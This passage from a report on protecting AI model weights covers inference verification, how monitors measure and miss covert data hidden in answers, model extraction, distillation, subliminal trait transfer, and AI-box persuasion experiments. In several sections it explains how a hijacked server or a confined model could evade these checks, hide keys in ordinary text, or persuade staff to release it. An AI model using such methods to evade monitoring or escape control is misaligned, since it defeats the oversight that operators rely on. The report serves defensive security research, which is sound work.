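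Two other kinds of check are less suitable. A zero-knowledge proof would let the inference server prove its arithmetic correct without anyone repeating it, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 15 days. Several methods that need less computation compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. A hijacked server could pass these checks by writing any text it liked and running it through the model, because the fingerprints show only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it.

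### Why honest servers disagree

Replaying an answer does not always give the same tokens, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds 0.4 to 0.4 and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the GPU divides up its sums. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identifies varying batch sizes as the main reason the same request gets different answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that in the company's test, a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it was set to choose the most probable token every time.

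These differences occur at relatively few points. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed and drew the answers as a branching tree. About 95 percent of the points in the tree had only one continuation, and nearly all the rest had two. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machine, where no other customers' requests interfered, 99.8 percent of the points had only one continuation.

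Rounding changes the choice of token only when two tokens are nearly tied. In the example above, a tiny change in the probability of "red" makes no difference if the seed produces 0.62, but it could change the token if the seed produces 0.50001. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of tampering at a near-tie and strong evidence where the correct token won easily.

The method that Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR measures this. Let sᵢ be the verification server's score for token i, gᵢ the pseudorandom number that the seed assigns to it, and T the temperature. The measure is

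d = maxᵢ(sᵢ + T gᵢ) − (s + T g for the token the customer received).

If the customer received the correct token, d is zero. Otherwise, d is the gap by which that token should have lost.

In tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Three hundred tokens were enough to distinguish a server using the wrong seed from an honest one, with almost no errors. Results were worse when the verification server had to accept several types of GPU as legitimate. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score then failed to detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 even with 10,000 tokens, though a few thousand were enough when both servers had the same hardware and software.

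### Limits on what passes the check

An attacker can hide data among the honest mismatches, and Rinberg and colleagues calculate how much. Their most general result, Theorem 5.1, assumes that the checker can estimate how likely an honest server is to produce a given answer from a given seed. Suppose it rejects any answer of L tokens whose probability is below 2<sup>−Lτ</sup>, where τ is a threshold in bits per token. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 2<sup>Lτ</sup> different answers can pass, and a choice among that many answers carries at most Lτ bits. If the attacker tries to pass on n random bits, its chance of success without detection exceeds that of pure guessing by at most

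ε = (2<sup>Lτ</sup> − 1)/2<sup>n</sup>.

This holds even if the accomplice knows the seed. The theorem also bounds how often the checker rejects honest answers, but that bound has no practical value. For a vocabulary of V tokens, it is V<sup>L</sup> × 2<sup>−Lτ</sup>, which is below 1 only if τ is above log₂ V, or about 16 bits per token. With a threshold that high, the checker would accept almost anything, so the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate on honest traffic.

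Theorem 5.3 gives a tighter limit for a simplified case. At most positions only one token can pass, but each position has an independent probability p of allowing q tokens. The leak is then at most

r = (p + δ) log₂ q bits per token,

where δ is any small positive number. The attacker's chance of passing on n bits exceeds guessing by at most (2<sup>Lr</sup> − 1)/2<sup>n</sup>, plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

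Rinberg and colleagues estimate from their experiments that p is 0.02 and q is 2, which gives about 0.02 bits per token. At that rate, a service that sends 1 TB of text a day could leak about 1.25 GB a day, so leaking a 1 TB model would take 800 days. Leaking a 256-bit key would take only 12,800 tokens, or about 26 answers of 500 tokens each.

The tighter limit depends on several conditions. The accomplice must not know the seed, which must contain more bits than the answer. The random number for each token must depend on the tokens before it, so that the server cannot calculate all the numbers in advance. The server must not have time to try many answers to find one with unusually many loose positions, which an operator could enforce by requiring a minimum speed. Rinberg and colleagues add that an attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties than usual, and that the loose positions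 might not be independent.

Their Theorem 5.2 sets stricter conditions and should give a lower limit, but the printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token for the same p and q. The formula treats every position that the server cannot control as an error, although a random choice between two tokens is right half the time. Correcting this gives about 0.0003 bits per token.

### From one day to 200

Rinberg and colleagues also measured how many tokens their checker would accept at each position, and assumed that an attacker could fully exploit that choice. They tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the possible leak was less than 0.5 percent of what raw tokens could carry, or about 0.08 bits per token. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB of text a day would take more than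 200 days instead of about one.

The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate for this result as "less than 10<sup>−2</sup>", or 1 percent of tokens, but its list of contributions gives 10<sup>−2</sup> percent, or one token in 10,000. The lower figure fits the rest of the paper better. The calculation counts every token that raises a false alarm as leaking the full 16 bits, so a 1 percent rate would by itself put the leak at 1 percent, twice the reported maximum. Even at one token in 10,000, about one in 20 honest answers of 500 tokens would contain a false alarm.

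The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a server that sends raw data instead of readable answers, which a perplexity filter would catch. Verification would slow a well-disguised leak about 18-fold, from 11 days to 200. A thief who first compressed the weights sixteenfold would need about two weeks. The operator still needs an upload limit, since a thief in a hurry may not care about detection.

Checking a small share of the traffic is enough to find a leak that affects many answers. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. Recognising these answers is harder, because a patient attacker can make each one look like an honest answer with a little rounding noise.

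### Evidence that accumulates

Rinberg and colleagues score each token separately and let the operator decide how to combine the scores. If the operator raises the alarm at the first token with a bad enough score, noise alone will eventually cause a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) presents a test that can run forever with at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

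The test works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. The researchers first use trusted traffic to measure how often an honest answer contains a mismatch at a position where the correct token won by more than a certain margin. They choose a cautious upper estimate of this rate, q. The monitor then starts with evidence M = 1 and updates it after every answer:

M → M × [1 + λ(A − q)].

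A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier answers. For example, if q is 0.2 and λ is 1, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 1.8 and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. For an honest server, the multiplier averages 1 or less. If a hijacked server caused mismatches in 60 percent of its answers, the evidence would typically reach 200 after about 20 answers.

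A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding 200 dollars, however long the game lasts. The monitor therefore raises the alarm at 200 dollars, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 0.5 percent. The researchers allow another 0.5 percent for the possibility that they underestimated q. The actual monitor runs seven of these bets with different margins and averages them.

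Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor against two attackers. The weaker attacker controls the server's choice of tokens but does not know the seed, so it often changes tokens where the correct one should have been well ahead of the alternatives. The stronger attacker knows the seed and can keep its changes close to the near-ties where honest mismatches occur. For each setting, the researchers drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 answers.

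| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Weaker attacker: median answers before the alarm | Stronger attacker: sequences detected, by bits leaked per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0% at 0.007; 46% at 0.018; 100% at 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0% at 0.010; 0% at 0.024; 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 6% at 0.010; 100% at 0.026; 100% at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0% at 0.007; 0% at 0.017; 0% at 0.030 |

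The monitor caught the weaker attacker in every sequence and never raised a false alarm. It often missed the stronger attacker, especially with OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Rounding can change which sub-networks a token goes through. This may be why the two models have more mismatches even without an attack, which an attacker can hide among, but four models are too few to establish the cause.

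Leaks that the monitor misses would take a long time to move a large file. At 0.030 bits per token, a service sending 1 TB of text a day would need more than 500 days to leak a 1 TB model, and the monitor would have far more than 250 answers to examine. The extra answers would help only if the attacker caused more mismatches than the upper estimate for honest output allows. But a small secret could leak within 250 answers. In the Qwen3-30B-A3B test, 250 answers contained about 70,000 tokens, enough to leak 2,100 bits, or eight 256-bit keys.

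The researchers also tried the simple rule of raising an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' classifier rated "dangerous". Within 250 answers, the alarm went off in at least 98 percent of the harmless sequences and in none of the sequences with the weaker attacker. A token counts as dangerous only if it is unlikely given the seed and falls outside the model's top choices. The weaker attacker used only top choices, while rounding noise in the harmless sequences occasionally produced a lower-ranked token. The result discredits this alarm rule, which Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed, but does not affect their limits on leakage.

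The experiment's servers handled one request at a time. A busy service would probably have more honest mismatches, which would give an attacker more cover. However, the accomplice needed to see the model's probabilities for the leading tokens as well as the answer. Anthropic's interface does not provide these probabilities, OpenAI does not list them among the features of GPT-5.6, and Google is phasing them out for its Gemini 3 models. Withholding them defeats the methods tested, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that a slower method could work from the text alone.

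### What the operator has to trust

Inference verification replaces trust in a large, fast inference system with trust in several smaller parts.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The verification server runs the right code | An attacker can make it approve anything |
| The log contains every answer exactly as the customer received it | The inference server can hide data in answers that nobody checks |
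| The attacker cannot predict or influence which answers the operator checks | The attacker can use only the others |
| The inference server cannot choose seeds or retry until it gets one it likes | The choice of seed can carry data even though every token matches |
| The verification server cannot leak | An attacker can take the weights from there instead, since it needs its own copy |
| No data leaves through timing, power or other side channels | Correct answers can accompany a leak elsewhere |

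The verification server is easier to protect than the inference server. It can run slower, simpler code, and separate teams could operate several such servers. It also needs to send out little more than a verdict on each answer, so a very low upload limit would be enough.

Seeds are more difficult. Rinberg and colleagues let outside customers choose them in one part of their threat model, but rule this out in their list of assumptions and advise operators not to allow it. Someone who controls both the prompt and the seed could search for combinations that leave the server more freedom. Keeping seeds secret from the inference server would require a separate, isolated machine to choose the tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not assume that seeds would stay secret if an attacker controlled the whole server.

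The 1 percent limit on false alarms also depends on calibration. The operator must have collected the honest sample while the server was uncompromised, and later traffic must resemble that sample. New software, new hardware or a change in what customers ask can invalidate the estimate. An accomplice can also send unusual prompts, so the operator cannot assume the mix of prompts will stay stable.

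### Exactly reproducible inference

The remaining leak depends on honest mismatches, so eliminating them should close it. A GPU runs many small programs called kernels, each of which performs one operation. These are unrelated to operating system kernels such as seL4. A batch-invariant kernel gives a request the same result regardless of which other requests share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab released a set of these kernels in September 2025, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding them to SGLang, another popular serving program.

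The early versions were slow. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead in SGLang at about 34 percent, and *CoRun* (2026) measured batch-invariant matrix multiplication at up to 36 times slower than the standard kind. *CoRun* mostly keeps the fast kernels and pads batches to a fixed shape, because most of these kernels then give a token the same result wherever it sits in the batch.

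By November 2026 the slowdown from making output reproducible had fallen much further. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few values that make the choice of kernel depend on the batch. In tests on two models, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the serving programs' own reproducible modes. *BlockLock* (2026) reports only 0.5 to 0.8 percent extra delay over ordinary padded batches, although that test used batches of four requests and answers of 64 tokens.

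With exact reproducibility, p in Theorem 5.3 is zero and only one answer can pass the check. Verification then becomes a test of equality, as Karvonen and colleagues point out. Any mismatch means that someone has tampered with the server or that something is broken, so an attacker can't pass off altered tokens as ordinary noise. This closes the channel in the choice of tokens for answers that the operator checks.

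It does so only if the verification server computes exactly as the inference server does, which usually requires the same type of chip and the same software. This weakens one of the main advantages of a separate server, because a flaw that let an attacker into one machine may also exist in the other. The quick check of a whole answer at once must also round numbers exactly as token-by-token generation does. Otherwise, the verification server has to generate the answer again, using as much computation as the first time. Many companies also use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues sketch how to verify this but have not tested it.

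Checking only a sample of answers does not adequately protect small secrets. A 256-bit key fits into 16 raw tokens. If the operator checks 1 percent of answers after sending them, a hijacked server has a 99 percent chance of sending the key out in a single answer that is never checked. To prevent this, the gateway would have to hold every answer until the verification server approved it. Exact reproducibility makes that more practical because honest answers would not fail the check. However, the operator would have to process all its traffic twice, and customers could no longer watch an answer appear word by word. A server could also still signal up to one bit per prompt by choosing whether to refuse.

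Replay also accepts every answer that the model computed correctly, so it cannot stop a leak that the weights themselves produce.

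## Leaks through correctly computed answers and the people who read them

A model that leaks as part of its normal behaviour still passes inference verification, because its answers are computed correctly. Rinberg and colleagues therefore exclude this case from their guarantee.

A model reveals some information about its weights even if nobody designed it to leak. Each answer shows how the weights respond to one prompt, and customers can collect millions of answers.

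### Recovering a layer from the outside

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered actual weights from commercial language models through the interface available to any customer. Earlier methods of reconstructing a network exactly from its outputs had worked only on much smaller and simpler networks.

The attack relied on the shape of a model's last layer, which turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the list by a table of weights, W, with l rows and h columns:

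scores = W × internal numbers.

The vocabulary size l is much larger than the length h of the internal list. In the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096, so every list of 32,000 scores is a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns, which are the columns of W. Someone who collects more than h lists can work out h, because the extra lists contain no new patterns. The lists also reveal W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

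Interfaces at the time showed the probabilities of only a few leading tokens, but they also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Together, these features were enough to work out the full list of scores. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the hidden dimension, h, which OpenAI confirmed. They did not extract the last layer of either version, but estimated that it would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. OpenAI had approved the work in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

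In the LLaMA example, W has about 131 million weights, just under 2 percent of the model's total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers underneath, because those layers do not combine their inputs by simple multiplication. They also proved that outputs alone cannot determine W exactly in a model of this type, since different tables can produce identical answers. This does little to protect the operator, because a thief could use any of those tables.

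OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. Every defence Carlini and colleagues considered takes something away from honest customers. Some developers adjust token scores to keep answers in a required format, so removing the feature would break their products. Adding noise to the scores could make the model less useful. A limit on adjustments per prompt works only if the operator tracks all its customers together, because an attacker can open many accounts. A milder measure, forbidding customers from adjusting scores and seeing probabilities in the same request, makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

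Several companies have since withheld token probabilities altogether. This also makes extraction harder, although slower versions of Carlini and colleagues' attack needed only the score adjustments. Inference verification would not have stopped the attack, because every answer it used was computed correctly.

### Copies trained on answers

Distillation means training one model, usually a weaker one, on the output of another. It is a less exact way of copying a model, but it needs only the text of the answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

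In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

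An upload limit would not have stopped this. At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million answers come to about 32 GB of text, or 3 percent of the size of a 1 TB model. The operator would also have had no reason to count them as excess traffic, since they were ordinary answers to paying customers.

In September 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made broader accusations in a joint advisory on distillation campaigns, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the companies accused. The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their strategy. They also report that Moonshot used a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

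The advisory dates DeepSeek's use of GPT-5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. When the White House made similar accusations in April, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called them groundless, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*.

Defenders have to recognise distillation by its pattern, because a single distillation request looks like any other request. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts that concentrate on a few valuable skills and arrive through coordinated accounts. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and hid distillation requests among unrelated customers' traffic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told O'Brien that separating the two would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

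The agencies recommend improving detection, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. Altered answers could interfere with inference verification, because the verification server would treat them as tampering unless the operator made the change through the prompt or settings and recorded it in the log.

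### How a distilled copy differs from the weights

A distilled copy has its own weights and often a different size and design. It imitates the original on the kinds of prompts its makers collected and may behave differently on others. Its makers need the chips, money and skill to train it, whereas someone who steals the original weights can run the model right away.

The copies also appear to be weaker. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote in April that foreign companies could not reproduce the full capabilities of the American models they distilled, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). DeepSeek's technical report on V4 places the model about three to six months behind the leading models. Lawfare notes that DeepSeek was also short of computing power, so that gap does not show how much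 capability distillation loses. A lead of three to six months is still small for a company that has spent heavily on protecting its weights.

Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with biological weapons. Stolen weights pose a similar danger, because a thief can train the refusals away.

The difference between a copy of the weights file and a distilled copy matters more if the model itself is trying to get out. A copy of the file would be the same model, including any behaviour its developer had never tested. A distilled copy can inherit only what affects the answers in its training data. Researchers have found that it can inherit traits that nobody can see by reading those answers.

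### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but numbers and separators, then trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student had never seen the instruction about cats, but it became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

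Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for cases where the student starts from the same weights as the teacher. Under certain conditions, training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject moves the student's weights in a direction consistent with how the teacher's weights changed. Their attempts to pass traits between models with different starting weights mostly failed, which suggested that a shared starting point might be necessary.

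Later experiments disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small adapter and left the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. With one adapter size, a student chose the wolf in 50 percent of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent without a system prompt. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as apparently brittle.

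*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect when all the weights were trained, and also between models that shared neither starting weights nor training data. The experiments mostly used Pythia, a family of small public models whose full training history is available, and compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table gives the share of runs in which a student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control did, and the typical rise in that preference in those runs.

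| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different design | 14% | 2.5 |

All these shares are above chance, so the effect does not strictly require a common starting point, though having one makes it much stronger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a common starting point matters because the hidden signal relies on internal features specific to one model. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at language in general.

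The signal can be very simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with randomly drawn numbers, preserving only how often the teacher had begun a list with each number. Between 40 and 92 percent of the effect survived in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. A filter that searches for mentions of animals would find nothing in either case.

Numbers may also be an unusually poor carrier. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies (Draganov et al. and Aden-Ali et al.) in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary text that the researchers had filtered.

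Subliminal learning is far too slow to be a practical way of moving weights. A choice among ten favourite animals carries about 3.3 bits, and the student models needed thousands of examples to acquire it. These experiments transferred a disposition rather than any part of a weights file, but a disposition may be what the operator of a misbehaving model most wants to contain.

The most likely receiver is the developer. If a confined model had an unwanted trait and the developer used its answers to train a successor from the same starting weights, the conditions would resemble the top row of the table. The trait could leave confinement in data that had passed every filter, without an outsider's help. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked traits through chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output, and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only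 slowly. Most of this evidence concerns harmless preferences in small models, so it gives little idea of how reliably a dangerous trait would survive.

### What a model would need to know about its weights

To send out its own weights through its answers, a model would first need access to their values, which never appear in the text it processes. Each weight influences the answer, but that does not enable the model to report the weight's value, just as people cannot report the strength of a particular connection in their brains.

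A program can print its own code if it contains a description of itself that it can use as data. A language model cannot do this, because it can only multiply by its weights and cannot look them up. Its developers could try to train it to recite them, but the training would change the weights, so what it had learnt would be out of date. Memorising a full copy of the weights would also take up all the capacity they provide.

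A model could instead study itself from the outside by sending itself prompts and analysing the answers, but it would be in the same position as any other customer. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer under favourable conditions, with tools that companies have since restricted. A model examining its own answers would face the same obstacle they did in the layers underneath.

The model would also need a receiver who understood its code, and a way to keep its place in the file across a huge number of separate conversations. If its answers had to look ordinary and carried at most 1.4 hidden bits per token, sending 1 TB of weights would take at least 5.7 trillion tokens, which a receiver collecting a million tokens a day would need more than 15,000 years to gather.

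No published experiment appears to show a language model reporting its own weights, and these obstacles make it unlikely that current models could. Information that the model can read is different. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model can be trained to take a secret from its prompt and hide it in fluent, harmless-looking text.

Inference verification would accept such an answer, because the altered model did produce it. The danger to the weights is therefore mostly indirect. A 256-bit key that unlocks an encrypted copy fits into about 180 tokens of ordinary text, so an operator should keep keys, passwords and pieces of the weights file out of everything the model reads, including the files and command results that an agent sees.

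### Persuading the gatekeeper

A model that cannot reach its own weights might still persuade someone with access to copy them out. Writers on AI boxing have worried about this for decades. The best-known evidence comes from two role-play experiments in 2002, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), played a confined AI and tried to talk a volunteer "gatekeeper" into letting it out.

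Both gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out, although the rules seemed to favour them. According to Yudkowsky, the two sides agreed only to keep the conversation secret and to talk for at least two hours. He would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first experiment and $20 in the second if he failed to get out. *The Singularity*, a 2014 article in the student newspaper The Manitoban, points out that a gatekeeper could have answered every argument by typing "beans".

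Yudkowsky never published the conversations. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list message from July 2002, he explained that readers of a transcript would decide that the argument would not have worked on them. Without a transcript, they would find it harder to be sure.

Secrecy made the experiments more unsettling but much weaker as evidence, because nobody outside can check what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would persuade anyone else. There were only two gatekeepers, both volunteers, and they had little to lose because no real AI was involved. In a later post, *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky quotes a reader who suspected that the tests were faked. He also describes three more experiments with higher stakes, of which he won the first and lost the other two.

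At most, these results show that one person can sometimes talk another into something the other had expected to refuse. They do not measure how often an AI system would succeed against trained staff. In AISI's more recent tests, described earlier, models tried to trick real people into adding malware to a software project, though they did so to complete a task, not to free themselves.

The risk to the weights depends on which people the model can talk to. A customer completely under the model's influence still has no access to the file, but an engineer with access could carry out more data on one disk than a covert channel could move in years. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the people who have access to the weights apart from those who work with the model. The operator can also require two people to approve any copy, so the model would have to persuade both.

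An answer can also cause a leak without persuading anyone. If a model writes a program and staff run it inside the protected network without reading it closely, the program can do whatever its permissions allow. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, the operator has to confine the program as strictly as it confines the model that wrote it.

### Why a perfectly sealed system is no use

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered whether people could keep a very intelligent AI in a "leakproof" environment that let no information out. He objected that such a system would be pointless, because people could not learn anything from it or even observe it. Once information comes out, it affects the people who receive it.

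This is the human version of the problem with noninterference, because an answer is useful to its reader only if it affects what they believe or do.

Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) responded to Chalmers by applying Lampson's confinement problem to AI. Yampolskiy proposed restricting both the format of the answers and the questions people may ask. A question counts as safe if people could have answered it without the AI, such as which of 12 proposed particle accelerator designs deserves funding. A committee of physicists could make that choice too, so they can judge whether the AI's answer is reasonable.

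The same year, in *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the "Oracle AI", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, the paper covers physical security, manipulation of the staff and which questions are safe to ask, among other subjects. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

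These proposals concern a future system far more intelligent than people. They also apply to less capable models and are easier to assess there, because the number of possible answers limits the leak in the same way for any sender.

### Answers in a fixed format

If a system must choose its answer from m options, the answer can carry at most log₂ m bits, however intelligent the system is. The table applies this limit to several formats.

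| Format of each answer | Most bits it can carry | Answers needed to leak a 256-bit key | Answers needed to leak 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 256 | 8 trillion |
| One of 12 options | 3.6 | 72 | 2.2 trillion |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 10 | 26 | 800 billion |
| 500 tokens of ordinary text | about 700 | 1 | 11 billion |

The operator has to enforce the format outside the model. The operator also has to release each answer at a fixed time, because the model's server could otherwise add information through delays. If the system can refuse to answer a yes-or-no question, it has three options, which raises the limit from 1 bit per answer to about 1.6.

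Fixed formats also leave a model little ability to persuade someone to release it. A model that can only answer yes or no cannot plead with its gatekeeper, offer a bribe or build a friendship over two hours. It also cannot supply a program for someone to run.

The model can still influence the decisions that people base on its answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can select one of about a million courses of action. A model that wanted a particular outcome could choose each answer to promote it while keeping every reply plausible by itself. Schroeder de Witt's point about small leaks applies here too. If an operator asks whether it is safe to connect the model to the internet, the yes-or-no format does not prevent the model from falsely answering yes.

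People can limit this influence by asking only questions whose answers they can check. Yampolskiy's rule does this by allowing only questions that people could have answered themselves. The system can then save them time but cannot provide answers they could not have found without it, and such answers are the main reason for wanting a very capable model.

Mathematics allows a better trade-off, because a simple program can check a proof that no person could have found. The operator could run the checker beside the model, keep the proof inside and release only the word "proved". Readers could rely on the result without trusting the model if they trusted the checker and had written the theorem statement themselves. But they would not see the proof, which many mathematicians consider the valuable part.

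Few other tasks have such a checker. In the experiment described earlier, a smaller model gained little more from asking Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions than from questioning itself. Better questions might help more, but no set of yes-or-no answers will replace a model that writes software or drafts a contract.

Restricted formats therefore suit a few uses where a short answer is valuable and people can test it. A developer might ask a powerful internal model which of several experiments to run first, or whether code contains a flaw, and have staff or weaker models do the rest. A company that sells a general assistant cannot do this, because its customers pay for the long, open-ended answers that give a model the most room to influence them.
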